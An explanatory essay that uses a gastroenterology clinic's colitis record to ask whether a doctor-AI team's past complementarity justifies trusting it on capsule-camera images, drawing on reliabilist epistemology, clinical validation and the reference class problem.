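# Establishing the reliability of a human-AI process for a new task from its past performance

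## What a human-AI process is and what its record contains

Suppose a gastroenterology clinic uses an AI system to help its doctors grade ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the large bowel, from endoscopic video. Over two years, the doctors and the system together have made fewer errors than either makes alone. The clinic now wants the doctors and the system to look for inflamed lesions in pictures of the small bowel taken by a swallowed capsule camera. Someone has to decide whether their good record together on colitis is a reason to trust them on the capsule images.

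Decisions of this kind arise wherever people and AI systems make judgements together, in medicine, forensic work, public administration and business. Two fields of research are relevant to them. Researchers in human-AI interaction study how well a person and a system perform together, and researchers in clinical prediction study whether a model that works in one hospital will work in another.

Real records give the clinic some reason for caution. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven sets of clinical results, three of them from a large evaluation in which 274 medical professionals judged endoscopic images with advice from a simulated AI system. On colitis, the professionals alone were right in 83% of their readings, the AI in 80%, and the two together in 84%. The same figures were 78%, 81% and 80% on capsule images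 of the small bowel, and 73%, 83% and 78% on colonoscopy videos of possible bleeding. The pair did better than either alone on colitis, but worse than the AI alone on the other two tasks. The participants may have differed between tasks as well as the images, so the cause is unclear, but someone who had seen only the colitis result would probably have wrongly predicted that the pair would also beat the AI on the capsule images.

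### The process and its single uses

A human-AI process is a person, or a type of qualified person, and an AI system that produce one answer together under a fixed protocol, which sets who judges first, how the person consults the AI's output and how the two settle a disagreement. In all seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians first gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw the AI's answer, then gave a final diagnosis. A clinic that showed the AI's answer first would have a different process, even with the same doctors and software. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, includes the order in the formal description, so "expert, then assistant, then AI" is a different protocol from "assistant, then AI, then expert".

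A human-AI process works on a task, which *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines by its possible inputs, its possible answers and its loss. The loss is a rule that assigns a number to how bad each answer is, given the truth. For the clinic, the inputs are colitis videos and the answers, in the simplest version, are "active" and "inactive". The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the clinic starts to count a missed case of active disease as worse than a false alarm, the loss changes and so the task changes, even if the videos and possible answers stay the same.

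One doctor reading one video with the AI is a single use of the process. Across uses, Ferrario and colleagues hold the task, the protocol and the AI fixed, while the cases change and different qualified doctors may take turns. The reliability of the process is its tendency to give adequate answers across the kinds of case for which the clinic uses it. "Adequate" mostly means "accurate", though in high-stakes work Ferrario and colleagues add a disciplined treatment of uncertainty and an acceptable balance between kinds of error. A process that is right nine times in ten still gives one patient in ten a wrong answer, and a lucky right answer doesn't make a poor process reliable. Reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, rests on this distinction between the reliability of a process and the correctness of a single answer.

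The reliability of the process can also differ from that of the AI inside it. Ferrario and colleagues allow that an AI too weak to work alone may contribute to a reliable process, provided the protocol limits its influence, for instance by sending doubtful outputs to a second reader.

### The record

A track record is a log of individual past uses of the process. A full record contains, for each case, the human's own answer, the AI's answer, their joint answer and the truth as later established. Ordinary monitoring of accuracy requires only the joint answer and the truth. Comparing the pair with the human or the AI alone also requires their separate answers, and Ferrario and colleagues point out that someone has to record the interaction itself to get them. Ten invented colitis cases show what such a record looks like.

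| Case | Truth | Doctor | AI | Joint answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| 2 | active | active | active | active |
| 3 | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| 4 | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| 5 | active | inactive | active | active |
| 6 | inactive | active | inactive | active |
| 7 | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| 8 | active | active | inactive | active |
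| 9 | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| 10 | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |

The joint answer is wrong in cases 6 and 10, an error rate of 20% on the record. Reliability is a tendency that extends to unseen cases, and ten cases give only a very rough estimate of it. With two errors in ten, the usual 95% confidence interval for the long-run error rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

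### Complementarity and the gain

Write L_H for the human's average loss over the record, L_AI for the AI's and L_joint for the pair's. The doctor errs in cases 5, 6 and 10 and the AI in cases 7 to 10, so with the simple loss L_H = 0.3, L_AI = 0.4 and L_joint = 0.2. A process achieves complementarity on a record when L_joint is smaller than both L_H and L_AI. The gain is the distance:

gain = min(L_H, L_AI) − L_joint

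Here it is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, or one fewer error in every ten cases than the doctor makes alone. Campagner and colleagues call the same condition synergy. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) calls it complementary team performance and notes that researchers had rarely observed it. It did occur in another of the studies Campagner and colleagues analysed, in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. The endoscopists alone were right 77% of the time, the tool alone 73%, and the two together 80%, a gain of about 0.03.

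The size of a gain depends on the choice of loss. If the clinic counts each missed case of active disease as five false alarms, the ten cases give losses of 1.1 for the doctor, 1.2 for the AI and 0.6 for the pair, and the gain becomes 0.5 in the new units. A clinic can rescore its record this way only if it kept the individual answers and not just percentages.

Some studies measure success as a payoff, where higher is better, so the subtraction is reversed and the gain is the joint score minus the better member's score. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an experiment on stock ordering, people working with a large language model scored 0.5338 on average, against 0.4842 for the better of the two members, a gain of 0.0496, or roughly 10%. Neither member was strictly alone, since the person and the language model each started from the recommendation of a conventional ordering algorithm.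 A record must therefore include a definition of "alone". For the clinic, the doctor's result alone is the grade the doctor writes down before seeing the AI's.

Comparing doctors who use the AI with doctors who do not is a weaker test, because it leaves out the AI on its own. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls success on this test "human augmentation". It cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people with AI did better on average than people without it, but significantly worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. If a clinic can show only augmentation, there might still be fewer errors if its doctors stopped overriding the AI.

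### Reliance

Reliance, in the narrow sense used by Ferrario and colleagues, covers only processes in which the joint answer must equal one member's answer, as when a doctor either keeps her own grade or takes the AI's. All ten invented cases fit that description. Complementarity is easily confused with reliance, but it also covers processes that can produce an answer neither member proposed. For example, if a doctor estimates a polyp at 8 mm and the AI estimates it at 12 mm, they may settle on 10 mm. Even in a yes-or-no task, the final answer can differ from both first answers when those agree. In the colorectal study, which had about 10,600 readings, both first answers were wrong and the final answer was right in 245, and the doctor abandoned a correct answer that the AI shared in 173.

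Other authors use "reliance" for the share of the AI's advice that people follow, but that share alone is a poor measure of results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and a person who follows its advice in two thirds. Joint accuracy is 100% if the person overrides only the wrong advice, but 33.3% if they override only correct advice.

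A process that only ever picks one member's answer can still show a gain. It does in the ten cases because the doctor and the AI err on different cases and the pair mostly picks the right answer. Ferrario proposes a stricter benchmark, which takes the smaller of the two losses on each case and then averages them. A process that only picks can match this benchmark by choosing the better answer every time, but it cannot beat it. In the table, the doctor and the AI were both wrong only in case 10, so the benchmark is 0.1. The pair's loss is 0.2 because the doctor also kept a wrong grade in case 6, where the AI was correct.

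Ferrario recommends the stricter test for work such as diagnosis, where errors on single cases matter, and the test does expose missed opportunities that do not show up in an average. Comparing averages is still more useful for the clinic's decision, which is whether to use the doctors alone, the AI alone or the pair. The clinic cannot choose whichever of the doctors and the AI is right on each case, because nobody knows which that is until the correct answer is known.

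### Where complementarity and reliability come apart

A human-AI pair can show a gain and still perform poorly, because the gain only compares the pair with its members. Suppose a doctor is right in 55% of yes-or-no cases, an AI is right in 56%, and together they are right in 60%. The gain is 0.44 − 0.40 = 0.04, so complementarity holds, but the pair is wrong in two cases out of five. If the two answers are equally common, tossing a coin would be right in half the cases. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, illustrate complementarity with a human whose loss is 0.75, an algorithm whose loss is 0.5 and a combined system whose loss is 0.45.

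If the AI has made no error on the record, L_AI is zero and no pair can get below it, so complementarity is impossible. But a doctor who adopts the AI's answer still takes part in a process that has never been wrong. Ferrario and colleagues use this case to argue that complementarity is not necessary for reliability. They also argue that it is not sufficient.

The arithmetic behind the example also applies to imperfect systems. The gain can never exceed the loss of the better member. If an AI errs once in a hundred cases, the gain can be at most 0.01, and a doctor who wrongly overrides the AI twice in those hundred cases adds more errors than she could have corrected. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related result in a mathematical model of a person who combines her own information with the AI's. Once the AI's information is precise enough, the AI alone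 does better than the pair. A clinic's process may therefore have improved even if its gain shrinks after an AI upgrade.

The clinic therefore needs two numbers from the record. It can use L_joint to help judge whether the process is good enough for patients, and the gain to help judge whether the process needs both of its members. If L_joint is too high, the process is not good enough for patients, however large the gain.

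### Three senses of "new"

How useful either number is for judging the next piece of work depends on what is new about that work. The smallest change is new cases of the same kind, such as next month's colitis videos from similar patients. Researchers who study clinical algorithms call the check for this situation internal validation. De Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, describe it as a test on data that the developers did not use for training but that come from exactly the same underlying population. They consider it necessary but not sufficient for safe use.

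The setting can also change while the task stays the same. De Hond and colleagues distinguish changes of time, place and domain, such as a move from adult patients to children. Even at the same clinic, patients two years from now may differ from those on its record. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue in *There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model* that nobody can definitively call a model "externally valid", in part because patients differ between settings even when they meet the same inclusion criteria. Both papers deal with algorithms alone. In a human-AI process the people can vary too, because another hospital has other doctors, with different training and different habits of deferring to a machine.

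Finally, the task itself may differ in its inputs, its answers or its loss. The capsule images are an example, because they show a different organ through a different camera, and the question is now whether a lesion is present rather than how active a known disease is. A change of task can be hard to distinguish from a change of setting. De Hond and colleagues treat a move from emergency to surgical patients as a change of domain, but it could equally be called a change of inputs. A list of what has changed is more useful to the clinic than the label. If the supplier has trained a separate model for capsule images, the AI belongs on that list too.

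Ferrario and colleagues define a process by its task, so the clinic would strictly be starting a new process, though with the same doctors and protocol. The colitis record contains no measurement of the new process. Any support for its reliability has to come from transfer, meaning that a result from the old task or setting also holds in the new one, or from a local test on a sample of capsule images with known answers.

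The clinic's case begins with the argument for trusting a new result because of a good record, since that argument determines what counts as evidence. The clinic then collects and reads its record, and looks for features of the task and setting that make a gain from doctors and AI working together likely to recur. From these it can calculate the performance to expect on the capsule images, and compare its confidence in that figure with how well earlier results have predicted later ones elsewhere. The harm a wrong answer could do determines how strong the evidence must be before the clinic starts, and changes in the AI, the doctors or the patients determine when it checks again. The clinic can then say how much of its case depends on the past record.

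## The argument from a good record to trust in a new result

When the clinic's doctors and AI grade a new colitis video, nobody can yet check the grade. The clinic accepts it because most of their earlier grades turned out to be right. Written out, that reasoning has three premises:

1. The process was usually right in the past.
2. The new case falls under the same process and the same kind of task.
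3. What was usually right on such cases will usually be right on the next one.

The clinic concludes that it is justified in accepting the new grade, though the grade may still be wrong.

The argument works best for next month's colitis videos and worst for the capsule images, but it can fail even for colitis. The clinic may have misjudged whether its past grades were correct, the new video may differ from the old ones in a way that matters, or the process may stop grading well. A patient who has never seen the record may not be able to use the argument.

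### Process reliabilism and computational reliabilism

Alvin Goldman proposed what is now called process reliabilism in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) reconstructs his reasoning. People regard beliefs formed by wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation as unjustified, and these processes often lead to false beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs, which people regard as justified. Goldman concluded that whether a belief is justified depends on the share of true beliefs its process produces. He left the required share vague, though it can be below 100% and must be well above 50%.

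That share can refer to the beliefs a process has actually produced, or to those it would produce across a range of possible circumstances. A track record measures only the former. The clinic needs to know how the process would do on videos that nobody has read yet, and most objections to the argument concern the step from the record to those videos.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the theory to computers in 2018, under the name computational reliabilism. No one can follow every step by which a large simulation or neural network reaches its output, so a user cannot justify the output by checking the steps. Because of this opacity, Durán and Formanek proposed to justify the output by signs of reliability that lie mostly outside the program. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) lists the four kinds of sign that Durán and Formanek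 began with, of which a track record is only one: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) calls such signs reliability indicators and sorts them into three families. Performance covers accuracy, error rates and other technical qualities. Scientific fit covers how well the system uses the concepts and theories of its field. Social practice covers how a community tests and disputes the system, such as through clinical trials, replication and open debate.

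Good performance can be worthless without scientific fit. Durán's main example, from the unpublished *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos, roughly 730 of them of people convicted of or wanted for crimes, and reported a score of about 95%. When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original labels did match some pattern in the photos. But the network was "usually right" only about which label a photo carried. No model of criminality connected the pattern to crime, and Durán concludes that Wu and Zhang had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal on the basis of a face.

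The clinic's record could have the same gap. If its colitis labels come from one senior doctor's opinion, the record measures agreement with that doctor. A higher score would not show whether her diagnoses are correct, which is a medical question.

### Past complementarity as evidence

Ferrario, Durán and colleagues apply the theory to a person and an AI system working together. On their definition, a third party such as a patient, manager or regulator is justified in believing that a joint answer is adequate for a task if and only if a reliable human-AI process for that task produced it. They support treating the pair as one process by drawing on the philosophical view that people can spread their thinking across colleagues and tools. Each family of indicators therefore has to cover the doctors, the software and the protocol together.

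| Family | Examples for a human-AI process |
|---|---|
| Performance | joint accuracy, overall and by patient group; stable results; doctors who override wrong advice; past complementarity |
| Scientific fit | a well-defined question; relevant inputs; validation under the intended conditions; a suitable balance between kinds of error |
| Social practice | training; clear roles; monitoring; incident reports; control of software updates |

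No single indicator establishes reliability in every setting, and the weight of each depends on the setting. Ferrario and colleagues treat past complementarity as a central performance indicator because it supports the claim that the process would have been less reliable if either the human or the AI had acted alone. They call its role "evidential rather than constitutive" because a performance gain from working together is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. They count complementarity as strong evidence when the gain is large enough to matter in practice, lasts over time, survives updates and foreseeable changes in the cases, and does not overload the staff.

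To take account of the burden on staff, they subtract a cost from the gain:

net gain = gain − λc

Here c measures the extra time or other resources that working together takes, such as minutes per case, and λ is the improvement that the institution demands for each unit of c. Suppose the clinic's gain is 0.1, and it demands that each extra minute per video lower the average loss by at least 0.02. If joint reading takes four extra minutes, the net gain is 0.1 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.02, so joint reading is worthwhile. If it takes six, the net gain is −0.02. Ferrario and colleagues want institutions to publish and defend their λ, since a hospital short of specialists may reasonably set it higher than one with staff to spare. A negative net gain is a reason to change the protocol, but it does not make the joint answers less accurate.

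It is less clear what the gain adds once the clinic knows the joint error rate. Suppose clinics A and B each have a joint error rate of 10%. At clinic A, the doctors alone and the AI alone also err in 10% of cases, so there is no gain. At clinic B, the doctors alone err in 20% and the AI alone in 25%, so the gain is 0.1. A random patient from either record had the same chance of a wrong answer, so the gain adds nothing to the joint error rate as a measure of past reliability.

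Given the gain, clinic B's doctors and AI must have reached their 10% error rate by preventing many of each other's errors. If they prevent the same kinds of error in new cases, the rate should hold. But it could climb to 20% or more if the AI makes unfamiliar mistakes on new images and the doctors don't notice them. A past gain is therefore good evidence about a new task only if there is reason to think that the corrections that produced it will recur.

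Ferrario and colleagues give two imagined examples, without measurements, that separate the gain from the other evidence for a process. In one, Jack, a mathematics student, does his exercises with a free large language model. The model skips assumptions, makes plausible mistakes and sometimes invents steps. Jack makes it produce alternative calculations, tries extreme cases and compares the results with his textbooks and lecture notes. He often catches the model's errors, and its output sometimes leads him to correct his own. This steady correction is nearly all the evidence for the process, because nobody has validated the model for the task and no institution vouches for it. Ferrario and colleagues rate the overall reliability as low, but they still hold that Lloyd, a classmate who has forgotten his homework, has some reason to accept an answer from Jack and the model.

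Jack's record may depend more on his textbooks than the example suggests. If he catches most errors by looking things up, then doing so is part of the protocol, and his record is weak evidence that the protocol is reliable on exercises that no textbook covers.

The second example is a forensic laboratory that compares short, noisy recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. A speaker-recognition tool produces a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the recording if the suspect were the caller divided by its probability if someone else were. Clarice, a certified examiner, checks the quality of each recording and documents her own assessment for the court. Under the conditions the laboratory has validated, she and the tool are both accurate and usually agree, so together they do only slightly better than the better of the two. Each extra round of comparison takes some of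 her limited time and delays hearings. The laboratory's reliability depends mainly on its practices: a validated scope, rules for when to give no answer, peer review, proficiency tests and version control. Clarice's process is highly reliable with almost no gain from combining her judgment with the tool's, unlike Jack's, which is only somewhat reliable despite a regular gain.

### Records that mark themselves

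A record of right answers is not evidence that a process is reliable if the process itself supplied the answers used to mark it. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave the standard example in 2000, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge shows, though she has no prior reason to think it accurate. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge works, every step uses a reliable process, so her conclusion seems acceptable under reliabilism. But she has only compared the gauge with itself, and she would have reasoned the same way with a broken one.

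Cohen replied in 2002 that the problem arises not only for reliabilism but for any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think the source reliable. James van Cleve added that theories which rule this out seem to lead to wide-ranging scepticism. This reply defends reliabilism against rival theories, but it does not help Roxanne find out whether her gauge is reliable.

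Several other philosophers make a more practical proposal. They call her procedure a "no lose" investigation, one that could never, even in principle, have counted against the hypothesis. Before it looks at any figures, the clinic can apply this test by asking which entries in the record would have shown that the process was unreliable. The record is not evidence if no possible entry could have shown this.

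A clinic would fail this test on the ten invented colitis cases if it never established the truth independently and instead recorded the joint answer as correct.

| | Error rate against the truth | Error rate with the joint answer as "truth" |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| AI alone | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pair | 0.2 | 0 |
| Gain | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The pair's errors in cases 6 and 10 disappear, and its record becomes perfect. The gain is the same in both columns by coincidence, but the gain itself results from how this kind of record is scored. Each member's "error rate" is just the share of cases in which the final answer differed from that member's own. Complementarity therefore appears whenever the pair has overruled the doctor and the AI at least once each, whether or not it was right to do so.

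A partly circular record is harder to spot. If the clinic sends patients for further examination only when the pair has flagged a lesion, the record will show false alarms but not missed lesions. The remedy is to label cases using a source that does not depend on the pair's joint answer.

### Which process, and which kind of case

Even an honestly kept record contains many success rates, and several may apply to the new case. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection against reliabilism in 1998, calling it "the generality problem". In their example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house. The process behind his belief can be classed as perception, as vision, or as the visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. Each type may produce a different share of true beliefs, and it seems arbitrary to pick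 one to determine whether Smith is justified.

For a clinic, this is a question about which line of a table to read. Suppose that a new colitis video shows a poorly cleansed bowel and that a newly trained doctor will grade it with the AI. The clinic's record might contain these invented figures:

| Past cases | Joint answers right | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All colitis videos | 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |
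| Poorly cleansed bowel | 75 of 100 | 75% | 65% to 83% |
| Poorly cleansed bowel, newly trained doctor | 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |

All three rows describe the new video correctly. The narrowest description matches it best but covers so few cases that the true rate could be anywhere from poor to fairly good. If the clinic kept adding details, the class would eventually contain only the new video, which has no record.

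Statisticians and philosophers of probability call this difficulty the reference class problem, in which the probability of an event depends on the class it is placed in. Critics have usually raised it against the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of it also arise for the other main interpretations of probability. He suggested that every probability is relative to some condition. On that view, the video has one figure given that the bowel is poorly cleansed and another given that the doctor is also new, and neither is the single correct one. He conceded that this leaves open which figure someone should act on, which the clinic has to decide.

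James Beebe proposed a rule in 2004 for choosing the class of cases. Among all the cases handled by the same information-processing procedure, the right class is the broadest one that contains the case in question and that can't be divided further by any feature that makes a statistical difference to success. By this rule the clinic should separate poorly cleansed bowels from clean ones, because the success rates differ, and should ignore the day of the week if it makes no difference. Dutant and Olsson objected in 2013 that the rule either fails to pick out a single class or makes reliability trivial. Reliability could become trivial because, with enough features to choose from, some combination will nearly always separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and every class will then have a success rate of 100% or 0%. The clinic's twenty cases are also too few to show which further divisions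 matter.

Juan Comesaña replied in 2006 that everyone faces the difficulty, not only reliabilists. A rival theory might hold that a belief is justified when the believer bases it on good evidence. Comesaña argues that any attempt to explain what it is to base a belief on evidence runs into the generality problem or something very like it. If he is correct, the problem is no reason to prefer a rival to reliabilism. Anyone who has to choose a row of the table still faces it.

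Goldman later argued that people can judge reliability without settling on a description of the process. If Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots with roughly the same technique each time, he can conclude that she uses some fairly reliable process, even if he cannot specify it. This seems true as long as she keeps shooting as before. If she moved to a different court and a heavier ball, Henry would need to know which parts of her technique produced the 80%. The clinic is in the same position when it turns from colitis to capsule images.

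Under Ferrario and colleagues' definition, the capsule images are a different task, so the claim that the new case falls under the same process and task is false. Widening the description to "professionals reading endoscopic images with AI advice" would make the claim true, but results can vary within such a wide class. In the evaluation of 274 professionals that Campagner and colleagues analysed, complementarity occurred in only one of the three parts, colitis.

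Before calculating any success rates, the clinic can decide how finely to divide its cases. The doctors write down which features they expect to affect accuracy, such as bowel cleansing, the reader's experience and the type of camera, and how many cases a group needs before they will use its success rate. If they chose the groups afterwards, they could search for one with a high success rate, and they would often find one by chance. Suppose that the process is right in exactly 80% of cases and that the clinic divides its record into 20 groups of 20 cases. The probability that a given group has at least 19 right answers is about 7%, but the probability that at least one of the 20 groups does is about 76%, so a clinic that quoted its best group would probably claim at least 95% accuracy for a process that achieves 80%.

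Choosing the class in advance ensures that the figures did not influence the choice, but it does not show that the clinic has found the one true class. The doctors can still leave out a feature that matters, so other experts need to be able to see the list and dispute it.

Choosing the grain includes choosing which period to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the temporality problem, which Frise raised in 2018. Weather forecasts are more reliable now than twenty years ago, so the success rate of trusting the forecast depends on how far back one counts. If the clinic's AI has changed during the two-year record, the clinic likewise has to decide whether the early cases belong to the process it uses today.

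### From past cases to the next one

Even if the clinic has honest labels and a sensible class of cases, it still has to assume that past success will continue. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that past success alone, which he calls "brute inductive" grounds, cannot justify belief in the reliability of deep learning, the method behind most modern image-reading systems. The general track record of deep learning is insufficient, in part because nobody has access to the countless failed attempts to train a reliable model. A particular model's accuracy on cases outside its training data is better evidence, but Duede thinks it is also insufficient.

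Duede's first reason is that training can produce many models that score equally well on tests but behave very differently in use, a condition known as underspecification. The scores can't show which kind of model one has. Second, in many fields, individually unusual cases are common when taken together, so even a test set with many of them omits most of those that could occur. Statisticians say that such data have "fat tails". Third, researchers could discard the fragile models if they could see what each one relies on, but the models are opaque. Duede still thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, on grounds that go beyond past accuracy.

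How strongly the objection applies depends on how the new cases differ from past ones. If next month's colitis videos come from the same source as a random sample of past ones, the error rate on the sample is a sound estimate of the future rate, whichever model the clinic uses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the error rate on 1,000 such cases differs from the long-run rate by more than five percentage points is below 1.4%. This holds however strange some of the videos are, because each answer can only be right or wrong. Fat tails matter more if a few rare errors can do enormous harm, since an average over ordinary cases may then miss most of the expected loss. For capsule images, the sample comes from a different source, so Duede's argument applies in full.

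Duede writes about models on their own, whereas a doctor using the AI may notice that an image is unlike anything it has handled before and disregard its advice. This is a reason for hope, but an old record with few strange images is weak evidence that the doctors will notice them.

Computational reliabilists can accept much of what Duede says, because they never rested reliability on performance alone. Durán adds that an indicator confers reliability in a new context only if the methods and standards behind it are reliable there too. His example is a face-recognition system that measures the distances between eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. It may have an excellent record on uncovered faces, but surgical masks hide some of the features its accuracy depended on. Durán advises suspending the judgement that the system is reliable until the masks come off or engineers adapt the method. Before moving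 to capsule images, the clinic could likewise list what its colitis results depended on, such as the doctors' long experience of inflamed colons, and check which items also hold for the small bowel.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows what can happen when nobody checks whether the conditions behind a good record still hold. Its engineers reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket had different flight dynamics, and the value for its horizontal velocity grew too large for the space set aside in the software. The rocket failed about 37 seconds after launch. The software's good record depended on a range of velocities that no longer applied.

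A process that is usually right may still make serious errors. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that one egregious error, such as identifying an innocent person as a suspect, can be reason to withdraw trust in a system, even if it barely changes the success rate. Durán replies that it matters whether the error was random or systematic. If independent runs under similar conditions produce the same error, chance is an unlikely explanation, and someone should look for an indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. In one of his cases, a drug-monitoring system in the United States flagged a patient as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were registered under her name. Nobody had checked whether the system could distinguish an owner's medicines from a pet's. The clinic cannot get an independent second run from a doctor who remembers the case, but it can give the same video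 to another doctor with the same AI and see whether the error recurs.

### Objections from inside and outside the machine

Ramón Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024), which became a book chapter in 2026, poses three challenges to computational reliabilism as a whole. The first concerns how external signs transmit justification to the system and its outputs. A hospital may have a careful validation programme, for example, but it takes a further argument to show that the programme gives us a reason to believe this particular grade. The second is that a device's reliability depends on features inside it, which external signs cannot replace. The third is that opacity conceals a system's errors as well as its workings, which makes failures difficult for an outsider to diagnose.

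Ferrario and colleagues answer each of them briefly. They want any claim of reliability to be supported by a wide range of indicators, all open to dispute, and they want institutions to report these indicators. They accept that knowledge of a system's internal features can contribute to the case, though they consider it often optional. They say reliability also requires monitoring, escalating doubtful cases and controlling updates, so that staff can anticipate, detect and act on failures.

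The most convincing answer is the one on errors, though it works better for detecting a problem than for diagnosing it, because a clinic can learn that its process has got worse without learning why. The answer on transmission is weaker. More indicators make the case harder to overturn, but they do not explain how any one of them bears on a single output. Part of the explanation may be statistical. If validated processes have lower error rates than unvalidated ones, validation is evidence about the error rate, which is in turn evidence about the next output. Someone would have to show that link for each kind of indicator.

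Schmidt and Blatt accept the general approach but think its original form neglects people. Durán and Formanek attributed reliability to the computation, but a belief also depends on how someone interprets the result. If a rescue robot labels an object "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may treat the label as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Whether an output belongs to a reliable process can therefore depend on who interprets it. Schmidt and Blatt's main example is a robot that maps radiation for the police. The map shows only radiation from solid objects, so an officer who does not know this could wrongly conclude that a contaminated laboratory is safe.

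Ferrario and colleagues do not discuss Schmidt and Blatt, but their account largely answers this objection because it assesses the person and the AI together and treats training as an indicator. The remaining problem is that "qualified" is a broad term. A newly trained gastroenterologist and a veteran may both be qualified to use the clinic's system but defer to it very differently. If their error rates with the system differ, the clinic has two processes to assess.

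Schmidt and Blatt also propose that a process should need a higher success rate to count as reliable when the moral stakes are higher. This draws on the disputed idea that practical consequences affect whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge. Someone who rejects that idea can reply that the stakes don't affect how reliable a process is, only how reliable it must be before a person acts on its results. On either view, the clinic needs better evidence where errors do more harm.

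### What a patient or a regulator can infer

A patient at the clinic has no access to the record. Process reliabilism oddly implies that if the process that graded her video is reliable, she is justified in believing the grade, even if she knows nothing about the clinic. Laurence BonJour objected to this kind of result in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable process, but most people would not call it justified.

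Schmidt and Blatt distinguish external from internal justification. A person's trust in a process is externally justified if the process is in fact reliable, and internally justified if the person can give reasons for thinking so. Schmidt and Blatt hold that anyone who has to act responsibly needs internal justification, and Durán and Formanek also asked for explicit reasons. Ferrario and colleagues' definition for patients and regulators is external, but the reporting they ask for is a way to supply such reasons. Lloyd can give better reasons than Norman if he has seen Jack's marked homework, but he has very little evidence if he has only heard that Jack uses an AI.

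Most patients have to get their reasons from someone who has examined the evidence. Schmidt and Blatt assign this job to certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and are themselves under expert scrutiny. A certifier needs a list of the system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers foresee, and what they have done about them. It also has to examine how people use the system and what training they receive. A patient would learn little about the joint answer from a certificate for the software alone, because the joint answer can be less accurate than the AI's own, as it was on the capsule images.

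The patient might also read that the clinic's doctors and AI do better together than either does alone. This puts no useful limit on the pair's error rate unless she also knows the error rate of the doctors or the AI alone. For example, if an independent evaluation found that the AI alone erred in 8% of cases, and the pair did better on the same cases, the pair erred in fewer than 8%. Even so, she could belong to a group for which the pair does badly, because an overall gain can hide losses in a subgroup. She should also consider that clinics with disappointing results may not have published them.

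Regulators are in a stronger position because they can demand evidence. Ferrario and colleagues recommend that they require monitoring, incident reports, documentation of updates and fresh validation when conditions change. They advise against making complementarity a legal requirement, since institutions would then optimise a yes-or-no comparison and neglect the reliability of the whole process. For example, L_H would rise if a clinic's doctors took less care over their unaided first answers. If L_H were the smaller of the two individual losses, the gain could then grow without any improvement in the joint answers. A regulator who asks for L_joint, measured against independent labels, removes that incentive. If the clinic cannot release patients' cases, the regulator can give its doctors and AI a set of capsule images with known answers and count the errors.

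## Collecting the record and reading what it shows

The clinic can't reconstruct most of its record afterwards. Once a doctor has seen the AI's grade for a colitis video, nobody can find out what grade she would have given without it. The clinic therefore has to log each case as it happens, and the doctor has to enter her own answer before she sees the AI's. Besides the truth and the answers of the doctor, the AI and the pair, each entry should contain:

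- a note if the AI gave no answer
- how someone established the truth, and whether that person had seen the other answers
- the kind of case, by the features that the doctors chose in advance
- who the doctor was, and how experienced
- which versions of the AI and the protocol they used

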